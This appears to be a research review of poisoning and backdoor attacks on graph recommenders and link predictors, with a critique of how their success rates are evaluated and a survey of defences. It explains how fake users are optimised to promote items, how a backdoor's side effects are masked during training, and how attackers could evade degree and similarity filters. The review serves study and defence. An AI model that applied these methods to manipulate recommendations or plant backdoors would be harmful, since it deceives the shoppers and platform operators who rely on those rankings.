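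Knowledge graph backdoors seem most likely in models that use a language model to score triples. These models read the names and descriptions of entities, so an attacker could insert a rare phrase into a description at prediction time, which is impossible when an entity is represented only by a stored vector. *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors* (2025) plants triggers in graph models built on language models, but those models classify nodes or graphs. *LLMAtKGE* uses a language model to choose which triples to alter from a shortlist filtered by meaning and position in the graph, but its attack has no trigger.

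The gap in the literature may exist partly because a trigger would add little. A seller who wants one drug to rank highly for one disease already knows the target, so the seller does not need a pattern that works on any target. Users supply the query, so the attacker does not have to act again after training. The attack also survives every retraining as long as the false facts stay in the graph.

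An attacker can stay fairly well hidden even without a trigger, because a large graph supports far more queries than anyone will check and a few false facts leave most of the answers unchanged. *Resilience in Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), a survey, describes MaSS as stealthy because the poisoned model still performs well on clean triples.

A trigger would be worth the extra effort if the owner regularly checked the answers the attacker wanted to change, or if the attacker did not yet know which answers to change. For example, a company that expected auditors to look up its ownership links could not rely on ordinary poisoning to hide one of them.

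## How are graph recommenders made to show chosen items?

Recommendation is link prediction with only one relation. A recommender answers (customer, buys, ?) much as a knowledge graph model answers (Marie Curie, born in, ?). It shows only the ten or twenty items with the highest scores, so only the top-ranked links matter. Attackers usually want to promote an item to thousands of people, so they try to raise its score for as many users as possible rather than for a single user.

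Most attacks on recommenders poison the training data with fake users. Li and colleagues' 2025 attack instead installs a backdoor that a single fake user can activate, but the attacker needs much more access.

### How recommenders score items

One method simulates a random walk that starts at the customer. At each step, the walk jumps back to the customer with probability α, and otherwise moves along a random edge, with higher-rated edges more likely. An item's score is the share of time that the walk spends on it in the long run. If p holds these shares for every node, then

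p = (1 − α) · Q · p + α · e

where Q contains the probabilities of moving between nodes and e is 1 for the customer and 0 for everyone else. According to Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, eBay and Huawei's app store have both used graph-based recommenders.

Suppose a customer has rated only a toaster, and eight other people have each rated the toaster and one other product. A seller wants to promote a blender, which scores zero because nobody has rated it. The seller registers a fake user who rates the toaster and the blender. With equal ratings and α = 0.3, the walk spends about 1% of its time on the blender, the same as on each of the other eight products. A second fake user with the same two ratings gives the blender twice the score of each of those eight and puts it first on the customer's list.

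LightGCN, a graph neural network, is the model that more recent attacks often target. It works like the graph autoencoder, but without node features, weight matrices or ReLU. It learns a starting vector for every user and item, then repeatedly combines the vectors of each node's neighbours:

h_v⁽ᵏ⁾ = Σ h_u⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ / √(d_v d_u)

The sum runs over the neighbours u of node v, and d is the number of edges a node has. LightGCN adds up a node's vectors from all the rounds, including the starting vector, and scores a user and an item by the inner product of their totals.

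Training usually minimises the Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR) loss, which compares an item i that user u has with an item j that the user lacks:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r_ui − r_uj)

Here r is the model's score. If the model gives the purchased item 1.2 and the other item 0.2, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31. BPR therefore trains the model to put items in the right order, without needing a cut-off for what counts as a link.

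### Choosing what fake users should rate

In early attacks on recommenders, known as shilling attacks, fake users gave the target item a top rating and other items more or less random ratings. Fang and colleagues instead calculated which other items the fake users should rate. Their attacker can read all the ratings and knows that the recommender uses random walks. The attacker adds a limited number of fake users, each of whom rates the target item and at most n "filler" items.

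The attacker wants to maximise the hit ratio, which is the share of real users who see the target item in their top N. Finding the exact optimum is computationally intractable, so the attacker builds the fake users one at a time:

1. The attacker treats the new user's ratings w as continuous numbers and uses gradients to minimise ‖w‖² + λ · Σ g(p_ui − p_ut), where the sum runs over real users u who have not rated the target t and over the items i on their current lists.
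2. The n items with the largest values in w become the fillers.
3. The fake user gives the target the highest possible rating. For each filler, the attacker draws a rating from a normal distribution fitted to real users' ratings of that item, so that the fake user resembles real ones.

The function g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x/b)) is a smooth substitute for counting hits, where x is the score of an item on the list minus the target's score. Fang and colleagues set b to 0.01. If the listed item has a score of 0.010 and the target has 0.005, g is 0.62. Raising the target's score to 0.020 lowers g to 0.27. The fake user can rate only a few items, so the ‖w‖² term is included to keep most of the ratings small.

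Fang and colleagues tested the attack in 2018 on MovieLens 100K, which has 943 users and 1,682 films, and on Amazon Instant Video, which has 5,073 users and 10,843 items. The table shows the percentage of real users who saw an unpopular target item (one with at most five ratings) in their top ten recommendations, averaged over ten targets. "Co-visitation" is an attack designed for another kind of recommender.

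| Attack | Video, 1% fake users | Video, 5% | MovieLens, 1% | MovieLens, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Random ratings | 3.17 | 25.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Co-visitation | 3.13 | 25.79 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Optimised | 5.76 | 28.45 | 0.42 | 1.31 |

According to the abstract, the attack can recommend an item to 580 times more users when fake users make up 1% of the total. This figure comes from Amazon Instant Video, where the hit ratio, the share of users who are recommended the item, rose from 0.01% to 5.76%, or from about half a customer per item to 292. Because the starting value is so small, rounding alone could put the true ratio anywhere between about 380 and 1,150. Fake users with random ratings increased the hit ratio about 317 times, so optimising their ratings slightly less than doubled the effect.

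Random fake users are effective at promoting an item on Amazon Instant Video because the average item there has fewer than five ratings. A 1% attack adds about 51 fake users, which makes an unpopular item one of the most rated in the catalogue. The average film in MovieLens has 59 ratings, so the nine fake users in a 1% attack add relatively little. Optimisation matters more there, but even the optimised attack got the chosen item recommended to only about four of the 943 users.

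Adding filler items lowered the hit ratio on MovieLens but raised it unevenly on Amazon Instant Video. The random walk probably explains part of this. Each filler connects the fake user to more customers, but also lowers the chance that a walk passing through the fake user goes on to the target. With equal ratings, this chance is 1 in 11 for ten fillers and 1 in 21 for twenty.

Fang and colleagues also tested fake users designed for the random-walk recommender on matrix factorisation. This method learns a vector for each user and item and scores pairs by inner product, without averaging over neighbours. On Amazon Instant Video, with 1% fake users and randomly chosen targets, the designed fake users raised the hit ratio to 41.58%. Random fake users raised it to 41.42%, so optimising for a different model added almost nothing.

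In the follow-up work, Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, mainly attacked matrix factorisation, but also extended the method to random walks. The new idea was to optimise the fake users against only the real users who most affect the target item's scores. To find them, the attacker estimates how much the target's score would change if a user's ratings disappeared. For a random walk from u, the influence of the edge between k and j on target t is

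(1 − α) · p_uj · M_tk

where p_uj measures how often the walk visits j, and M_tk measures how often a walk that has reached k continues to t. An edge therefore has a large influence if walks often reach one end and often continue from the other end to the target.

Choosing influential users improves attacks on graph recommenders only slightly. In tests on Amazon's digital music store and Yelp, it changed the 2018 attack's hit ratio by between −0.13 and +1.55 percentage points, with slight decreases in two of the ten settings. With 1% fake users on Yelp, for example, the hit ratio rose from 26.63% to 27.01%.

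### Poisoning graph neural recommenders

Two attacks from 2023 generate fake users with neural networks. GSPAttack, by Nguyen and colleagues, uses a generative adversarial network to produce the fake users' vectors and connections. AutoAttack, by Guo and colleagues, bases its fake users on the people the attacker wants to reach, such as customers who like cooking, and then learns which items to connect the fake users to. This suits a seller who wants to show a blender only to people who cook.

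Both attacks are harder to carry out if the attacker doesn't know which recommender the shop uses. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, measured this with an existing attack, RevAdv, which designs its fake users on WRMF, a matrix factorisation model. They added the same fake users to a film dataset and trained four recommenders on it. The targets' hit ratio rose by 32% on WRMF, 22% on LightGCN, 18% on SGL (a variant of LightGCN) and 16% on a model named after the BPR loss. Like WRMF, the last model doesn't average over the graph, so sharing that trait is not enough for an attack to transfer well.

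Xie and colleagues' remedy, SharpAP, makes the surrogate model harder to attack. The attacker trains the surrogate on the real and fake data, then shifts its parameters slightly in the direction that most weakens the attack. The attacker then adjusts the fake users slightly to strengthen the attack on this shifted model, retrains the surrogate, and repeats these steps a fixed number of times. Xie and colleagues report that this improved the attack's transfer on three datasets.

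The idea is plausible because LightGCN also produces one vector per user and item, so a matrix factorisation model with shifted vectors can imitate it. But a small shift covers only models close to the surrogate. Xie and colleagues assume that the worst case among these nearby models approximates the worst case among all recommenders, which may not be true.

Some recommenders are also easier to attack than others. In *When Graph Contrastive Learning Backfires*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used fake users with random ratings to attack LightGCN and several models that add contrastive learning to its approach. The contrastive models make two altered versions of the graph and learn vectors for each node that are similar in both versions but different from those of other nodes. These models kept their overall accuracy, but the attack promoted its target items more in them than in LightGCN.

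In LightGCN, the vectors of active users and popular items cluster together, while those of unpopular items stay at the edge. Contrastive learning spreads the vectors more evenly, which brings unpopular items closer to more users. This helps honest sellers of little-known products, but it also helps attackers, who usually promote unpopular items. Wang and colleagues built an attack called CLeaR that spreads the vectors further and raises the target item's rank. The attacker is assumed to have full knowledge of the model and adds one fake user for every 100 real ones.

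The results for SGL, a contrastive model, seem to conflict with this, because RevAdv promoted items less on SGL than on LightGCN. However, Xie and colleagues chose their target items at random, whereas Wang and colleagues' explanation concerns unpopular items. Xie and colleagues also measured percentage increases from each model's own starting point, so a smaller increase on SGL could still mean that more users saw the items there than on LightGCN.

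These are all poisoning attacks. *IndirectAD* (2025) is also a poisoning attack, even though it uses the word "trigger", because the attacker does not have to insert anything after training. Its trigger is a second item that is easier to promote. Fake users interact with both items, so the target item benefits from the trigger item's reach.

### A backdoor with one fake user

In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li and colleagues describe their attack, SNT-BA, as the first backdoor on a graph recommender. Its trigger is one fake user connected to all the target items, and the experiments use 20 of these items. For example, suppose a seller wants to promote 20 kitchen products (the target items) to customers who like cooking (the target users). The "candidate" items are all the kitchen products in the shop, including competitors'.

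The attacker averages the vectors of the 20 target items and feeds the result, f_s, into a small neural network that outputs the fake user's vector:

f_fake = σ(f_s W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

Three losses then train this network and the recommender together. The trigger loss applies when the fake user is in the graph:

L_trigger = Σ −ln sigmoid(r_ts − r_tp)

Here t is a target user, s is a target item, and p is another candidate. The loss falls as the seller's products move above competing kitchen products in the target users' rankings.

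This creates a side effect. Pushing competing products down in every round of training moves kitchen products in general away from people who like cooking. Even before the attack begins, the shop would show these customers fewer kitchen products than it should, and the operator might notice. The constraint loss counteracts this:

L_limit = Σ −ln sigmoid(r_tp − r_tn)

where n is an item outside the candidate group, such as a novel. The loss falls as kitchen products move above novels for the target users. The third loss, L_rec, is the ordinary BPR loss. The full training objective is

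L = α · L_trigger + β · L_limit + γ · L_rec

where α, β and γ set how much each part counts.

To test the constraint, Li and colleagues measured how often the seller's target items appeared before the attacker inserted the fake user. Without the constraint loss, these items appeared 22% to 49% less often than in a clean model. With it, the reduction was 5% to 16%, so the constraint hides most of the side effect, but not all of it.

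They also tried giving each target item its own fake user, and connected some of these users to fake items as well. Larger triggers slightly increased the exposure of the target items but did much more harm to other recommendations. Even one separate fake user per item substantially reduced accuracy, which supports using a single shared fake user.

### How one fake user can reach so many people

A fake user joined only to the target items is one step from those items, two steps from the users who have bought them, and at least four steps from all other users. LightGCN typically uses three rounds of averaging, so the fake user's vector never enters the vectors of target users who haven't bought a target item. For those users, the trigger can act only through the item. Li and colleagues mention "latent edges" that let the trigger affect users too, but don't specify which nodes these edges join.

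Pushing the vector at one end of a single arbitrary pair is unreliable because it may lower the pair's score. Pushing is much more reliable when the target is a group of similar users. If the vectors of people who like cooking all point in roughly the same direction, pushing an item's vector in that direction raises its score for everyone in the group. This resembles an attack on a node classifier, where every label has a fixed direction.

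In Gowalla, a record of the places people visited, the average place has about 25 visitors and the average user has visited about 34 places. A fake user with 20 edges would supply only about 5% of the total weight when LightGCN first averages the vectors of an average place's neighbours. To have a large effect, the fake user's vector must be unusually long, or training must have made the rest of the model respond strongly to it. Training the generator and the recommender together allows both.

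### Who could carry out the attack

To use Li and colleagues' attack, the attacker must control training, as an insider, an outside contractor or someone who uploads a ready-made model could. The recommender itself learns from L_trigger and L_limit, which an ordinary shop's training code does not contain. This combined loss changes the original training procedure, although Li and colleagues write that backdoor attacks do not. They call LightGCN a "surrogate", but report no test in which a separate recommender learns the backdoor from poisoned data alone.

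The attacker also needs access to the model after training, to write in the generated vector and run the averaging again. LightGCN learns each user's starting vector during training and has no features from which to compute one for a new user, so registering an account and buying 20 products would not produce the trigger. An insider could make these changes, but a contractor who has handed over the model probably could not. A recommender that computes vectors from profile information might let an outsider produce the trigger by filling in a profile, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

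By contrast, the 2018 attack needs only a copy of the ratings and the ability to register accounts, so it is much more realistic for a seller with no connection to the shop. However, on a service with 50 million customers, 1% of users would mean 500,000 fake accounts.

### Results on four datasets

Li and colleagues tested SNT-BA on Yelp, Gowalla, Amazon book reviews and MovieLens. The "access rate" is the share of target users for whom the attack succeeded, and "coverage" is the average share of target items in a target user's top ten. The table gives both in per cent.

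| Attack | Fake users | Yelp | Gowalla | Amazon | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20% of users | 22 / 15 | 27 / 21 | 24 / 17 | 19 / 14 |
| GSPAttack | Not stated | 68 / 53 | 75 / 62 | 63 / 55 | 68 / 51 |
| AutoAttack | 10% | 81 / 56 | 87 / 77 | 82 / 64 | 85 / 65 |
| SNT-BA | 1 user | 100 / 71 | 99 / 92 | 99 / 87 | 100 / 89 |

The description of the access rate doesn't define success. One passage suggests it means having target items in the top ten, while according to the abstract, exposure reached at least 50% for 99% of target users. Another tested attack, which copies the most active target users, had an access rate of 42% and a coverage of 53% on Gowalla. Coverage couldn't be the higher of the two if one target item were enough for success, because users without any would bring it below the access rate. Unless those numbers are a misprint, success probably means that target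 items fill at least half of the list.

By either definition, SNT-BA had by far the strongest effect, and it used only one fake user. But the comparison is uneven, because the other attacks only add data, while SNT-BA also changes the recommender's training objective. A fairer comparison would give a poisoning attack the same control over training.

The high coverage is also a weakness. On Gowalla, about nine of the ten places recommended to a target user are the attacker's. An attacker who wanted to avoid complaints would probably promote only one or two, but the experiments don't test that.

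### How much accuracy the attack costs

Li and colleagues say that the attack reduces recommendation accuracy by no more than 5%. They measure accuracy with HR@20, the share of a user's top 20 items that the user has interacted with. Despite its name, this differs from the hit ratio of a target item. The table compares a clean model with the backdoored one, before and after the attacker inserts the fake user.

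| HR@20 (%) | Yelp | Gowalla | Amazon | MovieLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 34.12 | 53.22 | 20.13 | 76.05 |
| Backdoored, no trigger | 33.72 | 51.57 | 18.54 | 74.84 |
| Backdoored, with trigger | 32.45 | 49.97 | 17.09 | 73.24 |
| Total fall, in points | 1.67 | 3.25 | 3.04 | 2.81 |
| Total fall, relative to the clean model | 4.9% | 6.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% |

The claim holds only in percentage points. On Amazon, accuracy fell three points from 20%, so the model lost 15% of its correct recommendations. About half of that loss was present before the attacker inserted the trigger, when the backdoor is supposed to be invisible.

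The paper's list of "decline rates" for the model without the trigger mixes absolute and relative declines. The values for Gowalla (0.0165) and MovieLens (0.0121) are absolute, while the value for Amazon (0.0789) is relative. The value for Yelp (0.0394) matches neither, since accuracy there fell by 0.0040, or 1.2% in relative terms.

The accuracy scores are also surprisingly high. Li and colleagues kept 20% of each dataset for testing, which leaves about four test items for the average MovieLens user, who has about 22 interactions in their data. If only those counted as hits, the average HR@20 could not exceed about 22%, yet the clean model scored 76%. On Gowalla the limit would be about 34%, and the clean model scored 53%. The scores probably include items from the training data. If so, they partly measure how well the model reproduces interactions it was trained on, and are weaker evidence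 of whether it still makes good new recommendations.

The accuracy scores may not reflect most of the damage to targeted users. On MovieLens, target items take up an average of 8.9 of the top 10 places on a targeted user's list, which leaves at most 11.1 of the top 20 for other films. An HR@20 of 73.24% would require 14.6 correct items, so the average must either include many users who were not targeted or count some of the promoted films as correct. Li and colleagues do not report how many users were targeted or give a separate accuracy score for them.

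### Permanent promotion or a switch

Fake users who poison the training data visibly promote an item from the next retraining until the operator finds and removes them. With SNT-BA, recommendation lists look almost normal until the attacker inserts the fake user that activates the backdoor. A seller could pass an inspection, insert the fake user for a week before Christmas, and then remove it.

Poisoned ratings still affect a recommender after retraining, because they stay in the database and every new model learns from them. SNT-BA's backdoor is in the trained parameters, and nothing in retraining with the ordinary loss would preserve it. For the backdoor to last, the attacker would need to control every training run, or the shop would have to use the same model for a long time.

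Frequent retraining also makes poisoning easier to switch on and off. If a shop retrains every night, an attacker can add fake users one evening and delete their ratings a few days later, and the promotion starts and stops about a day after each change. An outsider therefore gets much of what SNT-BA's switch offers, but needs many accounts and cannot activate items within minutes.

In principle, a backdoor also lets the attacker choose the target after training. Li and colleagues describe their trigger as working for any target item, and the generator could compute a fake user for a new set of products. But they do not report a test on items left out of the trigger loss. If the backdoor works only for the 20 items used in training, the attacker has to choose the products before training, as a poisoner does.

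An attacker who controls training could also promote items without a trigger by adding a loss term that always favours those items, and an insider might be able to edit the recommendation lists directly. For someone with that much access, the main advantage of a backdoor is that it stays hidden until the attack begins.

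## Do the reported success rates show that the model learned a backdoor?

The attack success rate (ASR) doesn't distinguish between predictions the model learned from poisoned data and predictions any link predictor would make with the same extra node. The single-node and bridge-node triggers always connect to both target nodes, and Link-Backdoor's trigger can too. This gives the target nodes a common neighbour, which is ordinary evidence of a link.

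A shared neighbour is good evidence of a link. *Evaluating Graph Neural Networks for Link Prediction* (Li, Shomer and colleagues, 2023) compared simple formulas with neural networks on ogbl-collab, a large network of scientific collaborations. In the paper's harder test, second and third place went to two formulas that involve no learning and give higher scores to pairs with shared neighbours. A good predictor should therefore respond to shared neighbours, including any that an attacker adds.

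### What a shared neighbour does to a clean model

The effect can be calculated for a simplified encoder. Suppose A and B are unlinked nodes with d_A and d_B neighbours, and the attacker joins a new trigger node to both. The encoder multiplies every node's features by learned weights, then replaces each node's vector with the plain average of its own and its neighbours' transformed features. A now averages d_A + 2 vectors: its own, its old neighbours', and the trigger's. If τ is the trigger's transformed vector and r_A is the sum of all the others, then

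z_A = (r_A + τ) / (d_A + 2)

and z_B has the same form. Their inner product is

z_A · z_B = ( r_A · r_B + τ · (r_A + r_B) + s² ) / ( (d_A + 2)(d_B + 2) )

where s is the length of τ. If A and B had nothing in common, r_A · r_B is zero. If the trigger's vector is also orthogonal to all the others, the middle term is zero as well, which leaves

s² / ( (d_A + 2)(d_B + 2) )

This is positive for any trigger with features, whether or not the attacker poisoned the training data.

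The GAE's averaging weights also depend on how many edges the trigger has. With those weights, the remaining term is s² / ( d_t · √((d_A + 2)(d_B + 2)) ), where d_t counts the trigger's edges, including its self-link. The table shows the resulting link probability when A and B have the same number of neighbours. Without the trigger, every pair would score exactly 0.5.

| Old neighbours of each target node | Plain average, s = 1 | Plain average, s = 4 | GAE weights, s = 4, trigger with 2 neighbours | GAE weights, s = 4, trigger with 56 neighbours |
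|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, every cell counts as a successful attack, because even those that round to 0.50 are slightly above it. Real models are less obliging. Training pushes many unlinked pairs below 0.5, features overlap, and the middle term can be negative. If only the middle term is zero, the plain-average model predicts a link whenever the pair's old inner product was above

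−s² / ( (d_A + 1)(d_B + 1) )

With s = 4 and four neighbours each, that covers every pair to which the clean model gave a probability above about 0.35, but with nine neighbours each, the threshold rises to 0.46. The trigger is therefore less effective on a clean model when the graph is denser, and most of the reported success rates follow the same pattern.

A second round of averaging adds another effect. A's features reach B through the trigger, and B's reach A. If A and B have no other neighbours and the encoder has no ReLU, two rounds of plain averaging give an inner product of

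(5/72)(a² + b²) + (25/144)s²

where a and b are the lengths of A's and B's own transformed features. Even a trigger with blank features (s = 0) produces a probability of 0.90 when a and b are both 4.

Poisoning can strengthen the trigger by changing the learned weights so that the trigger's features produce a longer vector. In the plain-average model with four neighbours each, raising the probability from 0.61 to 0.95 would require s to grow from 4 to about 10. That growth would be a learned response, but the model would have produced the probability of 0.61 even without poisoning.

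### The clean-model control

To separate the two, a researcher can attach the same trigger to the same pairs in a model trained on clean data. These invented percentages of pairs predicted as linked show why it matters:

| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 6% | 71% |
| Backdoored model | 7% | 95% |

A paper would report an attack success rate of 95%. The trigger raised the share of predicted links by 65 percentage points in the clean model and by 88 in the backdoored one, so poisoning added 23 points. The other 65 points are the effect of an evasion attack, because the trigger produces them even in the clean model.

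The test needs no extra training, since any study that reports a benign performance drop already has a clean model. But the trigger should have the same features and the same number of edges in both models. With the GAE's weights, a trigger node would lose almost all of its structural effect if it were joined to a thousand test pairs at once, but would keep it if the pairs were tested one at a time.

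Zheng and colleagues report no such test for Link-Backdoor, and Sun and colleagues report none for the single-node attack. Sun and colleagues did vary the poisoning rate, which gives indirect evidence. On Cora, the success rate against ARVGA rose from 74.82% with five poisoned pairs to 94.72% with 135. The trigger had the same features and joined the target pair in the same way throughout, and the extra edges it gained in training could only have weakened the structural effect, so the 20-point rise must have come from learning. Against the GAE, the same change added only 4.4 points, because the rate was already 95.39% with five pairs. Sun and colleagues don't report the rate with zero poisoned pairs, which could be anywhere below 95.39%.

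The test of larger triggers is less informative. Clean training barely changes the weights of rare words from their random starting values, so the sum of the weights of k such words has a squared length roughly proportional to k. Going from three words to 72 would therefore multiply s² by about 24 even in a clean model, so a higher success rate is not evidence of a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues screened the target links for Dyn-Backdoor with a clean model, but only without the trigger. The clean model's predictions might also have changed with the trigger present.

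The clean-label attack of Mo and colleagues needs the same control, because correct labels give the model less reason to learn the trigger.

### Random triggers and weak predictions

Zheng and colleagues compared their optimised trigger with one made of random new nodes. On Cora with a GAE, the random trigger succeeded 77.38% of the time and the optimised one 81.25%, so the gradient calculations added less than four percentage points.

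The difference depends heavily on the model. The table averages the 2022 results over the five graphs. Confidence is the mean probability the model assigned to the false links it predicted.

| Model | ASR, random (%) | ASR, optimised (%) | Confidence, random | Confidence, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 66.7 | 76.4 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| VGAE | 73.7 | 82.6 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| ARVGA | 67.9 | 81.6 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
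| ARGA | 62.8 | 85.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| GIC | 35.8 | 90.6 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

Zheng and colleagues also put the random trigger in the training data, so it is not a clean-model control, and its success may include some learning. The gap between the random and optimised triggers may include some evasion, because a trigger optimised with a model's gradients should work better than a random one even without poisoning. The comparison therefore measures the value of optimising the trigger, and the gap can't be taken as the size of the backdoor created by planting it.

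Confidence is a better clue. It is averaged over only the successful attacks, so it can't fall below the cut-off. The lowest of the study's 125 values is 0.525, which suggests a cut-off of 0.5. On Cora with a GAE, mean confidence was 0.613 for the optimised trigger and 0.598 for the random one, which correspond to inner products of about 0.46 and 0.40. The simplified clean model gives an inner product of 0.44 for nodes with four neighbours, the average in Cora, when s is 4. This match depends on the choice of s and doesn't prove anything about the real model, but a modest structural effect would be enough to produce scores like these.

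Such a false link might also rank too low for anyone to see. If the model scored 1% of Cora's 3.66 million unlinked pairs above 0.61, about 36,600 other false links would rank ahead of the attacker's.

In Link-Backdoor, the results for GIC are the strongest evidence that a model learned to respond to the trigger. On Cora, Cora_ML and Citeseer, the optimised trigger succeeded at least 99% of the time with a mean confidence of at least 0.98, while the random trigger succeeded at most 42% of the time. A shared neighbour alone can't explain that difference. GIC's AUC also fell sharply on these graphs, which shows that poisoning changed the model, though some of the change was general damage.

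Dyn-Backdoor also moved scores much further. On Radoslaw, the scores of the invented links that succeeded rose from below 0.1 to an average of 0.99 in DDNE, 0.98 in DynAE, 0.90 in DynRNN, 0.89 in E-LSTM-D and 0.73 in DynAERNN. These are large increases, but without the missing control we can't tell whether the models learned this response or would have had it without the poisoning.

### Comparing attacks across papers

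Success rates from different papers are hard to compare, partly because poisoning rates have different denominators. The rate is a share of nodes for the single-node attack and a share of training edges for the bridge-node attack, so 1% on the Physics dataset means 345 pairs in the first case and about 2,100 in the second.

Papers can report different sizes for the same graph. Zheng and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both list 327,576 edges for the CS graph, which would give each node about 36 neighbours. The average of 8.9 neighbours listed with the bridge-node results implies about 82,000 edges, a quarter as many. The counts for Physics agree, so the larger CS figure probably counts each edge several times. CS is still denser than the citation graphs, but by much less than 327,576 edges would imply.

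Sun and colleagues took Link-Backdoor's results from the original paper instead of running the attack themselves, and made a harmless error in copying 82.85% as 82.25%. More importantly, neither paper reports how many neighbours the tested pairs had. In the simplified model, a trigger with s = 4 gives a probability of 0.98 for a pair of isolated nodes but 0.61 for a pair with four neighbours each, so the choice of pairs could affect the success rate more than the choice of attack.

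The same problem affects research on ordinary link prediction. Li and colleagues found that many studies copy scores for baseline models from earlier papers, although retuning often improves those models considerably. The published score of 57.52 for the model Neo-GNN on ogbl-collab would have placed it seventh in their comparison. When they included the validation edges in the graph at test time, as the other methods did, it scored 66.13 and came first.

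They also tuned the GAE, raising its AUC on Cora from the originally reported 91.00% to 95.08%. Zheng and colleagues' clean GAE scored 90.67%, so they attacked a weaker model than they could have built. A better-tuned GAE might be easier or harder to attack.

A benign performance drop of one AUC point or less is not precise enough to rank attacks by stealth. At a 1% poisoning rate, Sun and colleagues' backdoored GAE scored 1.30 points higher on Cora than their clean one, a difference about four times the variation that Li and colleagues measured between training runs. Poisoning is unlikely to have improved the model, so the two models may have differed in some other way, such as how the researchers split the data.

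### Easy test pairs

The usual test set pairs each hidden link with a randomly chosen non-link. Li and colleagues found that almost none of these non-links have a shared neighbour. On Cora, counting shared neighbours gives an AUC of 70.85%, which means that about 42% of the hidden links have a shared neighbour if practically none of the non-links do.

This makes the test almost useless for detecting the confound. A rule that predicts a link whenever two nodes share a neighbour would make hardly any false predictions on the test set, since nearly every test pair with a shared neighbour is a real link. It would also predict a link for every pair that an attacker joined to a trigger node. By the usual measures, the rule would have a success rate of 100% and no benign performance drop, even though it isn't trained and so can't be poisoned.

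AUC can also be high when a model fails at the top of the ranking, the part users see. On ogbl-ppa, another large benchmark, Li and colleagues scored pairs by the length of the shortest path between them. The AUC was 99.13%, but Hits@100 was zero, meaning that no real links ranked in the top 100.

HeaRT is a proposed harder test. For each real link, it selects 500 non-links that each include one of the link's two nodes. It chooses them based on shared neighbours, closeness in the graph and similar features, so that they are plausible links.

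| GAE results from 2023 | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, random non-links (%) | 95.08 | 97.06 | 97.47 |
| MRR, random non-links (%) | 29.98 | 63.33 | 16.67 |
| MRR, HeaRT (%) | 18.32 | 25.25 | 5.27 |
| Hits@10, HeaRT (%) | 37.95 | 49.65 | 10.50 |

The harder test is still difficult for later models. *TGSBM* (2026) reports that its new predictor had the highest MRR in its comparison on Cora, at 16.98%. This is lower than the 18.32% that Li and colleagues measured for the much older GAE, which is another sign that results depend heavily on the set-up.

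HeaRT would be a more useful benchmark for attack studies. On Cora, a real hidden link reaches the top ten about 38% of the time. If an attacker's false links reached the top ten as often against the same candidates, they would be as visible as real ones. A false link with a score of 0.61 might fall well short of the top ten, because many of the competing pairs also have shared neighbours.

No published link backdoor appears to have been evaluated with this test or on any of the four large link-prediction benchmarks that Li and colleagues used. The largest graph in the fixed-graph attack papers is Physics, with 34,493 nodes. The choice of target model may be part of the reason. In Li and colleagues' tests, the GAE needed more than 50 gigabytes of graphics memory on three of the four benchmarks, and its AUC on the fourth, ogbl-ddi, was only 75.34%. An attack's success on a GAE is therefore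 weak evidence about the predictors people would use at that scale.

Those predictors could change the results in either direction. Many replace the inner product with a learned decoder, which need not raise a pair's score when both nodes' embeddings shift in the same direction. Others, such as NCN, receive information about common neighbours directly, so a clean version might respond to a trigger node more strongly than a GAE. The ogbl-ddi benchmark would be a clear test because its nodes have no features. The single-node attack could not use rare words there, so any success would have to come from the edges.

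## Which defences have been tested on link predictors?

A clean model may already predict many of the links an attacker wants, so a defence has to address the trigger's effect on a clean model's scores as well as anything the model learned from poisoned data. A defender can clean the training graph, make training less sensitive to false data, inspect the finished model, or filter its inputs at prediction time. Researchers seem to have tested few of these measures against link backdoors. T-SHIELD, the defence with the most detailed results, protects event-stream models from poisoning that lowers overall accuracy.

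### Cleaning the training graph

Two simple filters could be used against the single-node attack. A degree check looks for nodes with unusually many neighbours, and a similarity filter removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features. *Homophily-Guided Backdoor Attacks on GNN-Based Link Prediction* says that both high degree and dissimilar features make single-node triggers detectable. The claims below about both filters are inferred from how the attacks work, except where a test is named.

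A degree check should find a trigger node shared by 27 poisoned pairs on Cora, but the attacker can easily adapt. Sun and colleagues achieved a high success rate against the GAE with only five poisoned pairs, which give the trigger node at most ten neighbours. The attacker could also make nine copies of the trigger node and use each for three pairs. Each copy would have at most six neighbours, and the same rare words would still appear with every false link. A search for nodes with identical features would find the copies unless the attacker varied them slightly.

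A degree check cannot reliably identify bridge nodes. Each one has two neighbours, fewer than the average paper, and a rule that removed every node with two neighbours would also remove many genuine papers.

Dai, Lin and colleagues proposed a similarity filter called Prune for node classifiers. For papers described by words, a common measure of similarity is the cosine, which is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two word counts. These invented numbers show what the filter would do to each kind of edge:

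| Edge | Words at each end | Shared words | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two genuinely linked papers | 20 and 20 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Target paper and rare-word trigger | 20 and 14 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Target paper and bridge node | 20 and 30 | 10 | 0.41 |
| False link between two target papers | 20 and 20 | 1 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.1 removes the rare-word trigger's edge but keeps the bridge node's edge. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because it would remove the genuine link before the bridge node's edge. The filter does remove the false link, because the bridge-node attack poisons pairs to which a clean model gives a low link probability.

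Even perfect cleaning of the training graph would leave the bridge-node attack mostly effective, since its success fell by just 5 to 9 points when bridge nodes were added only at prediction time.

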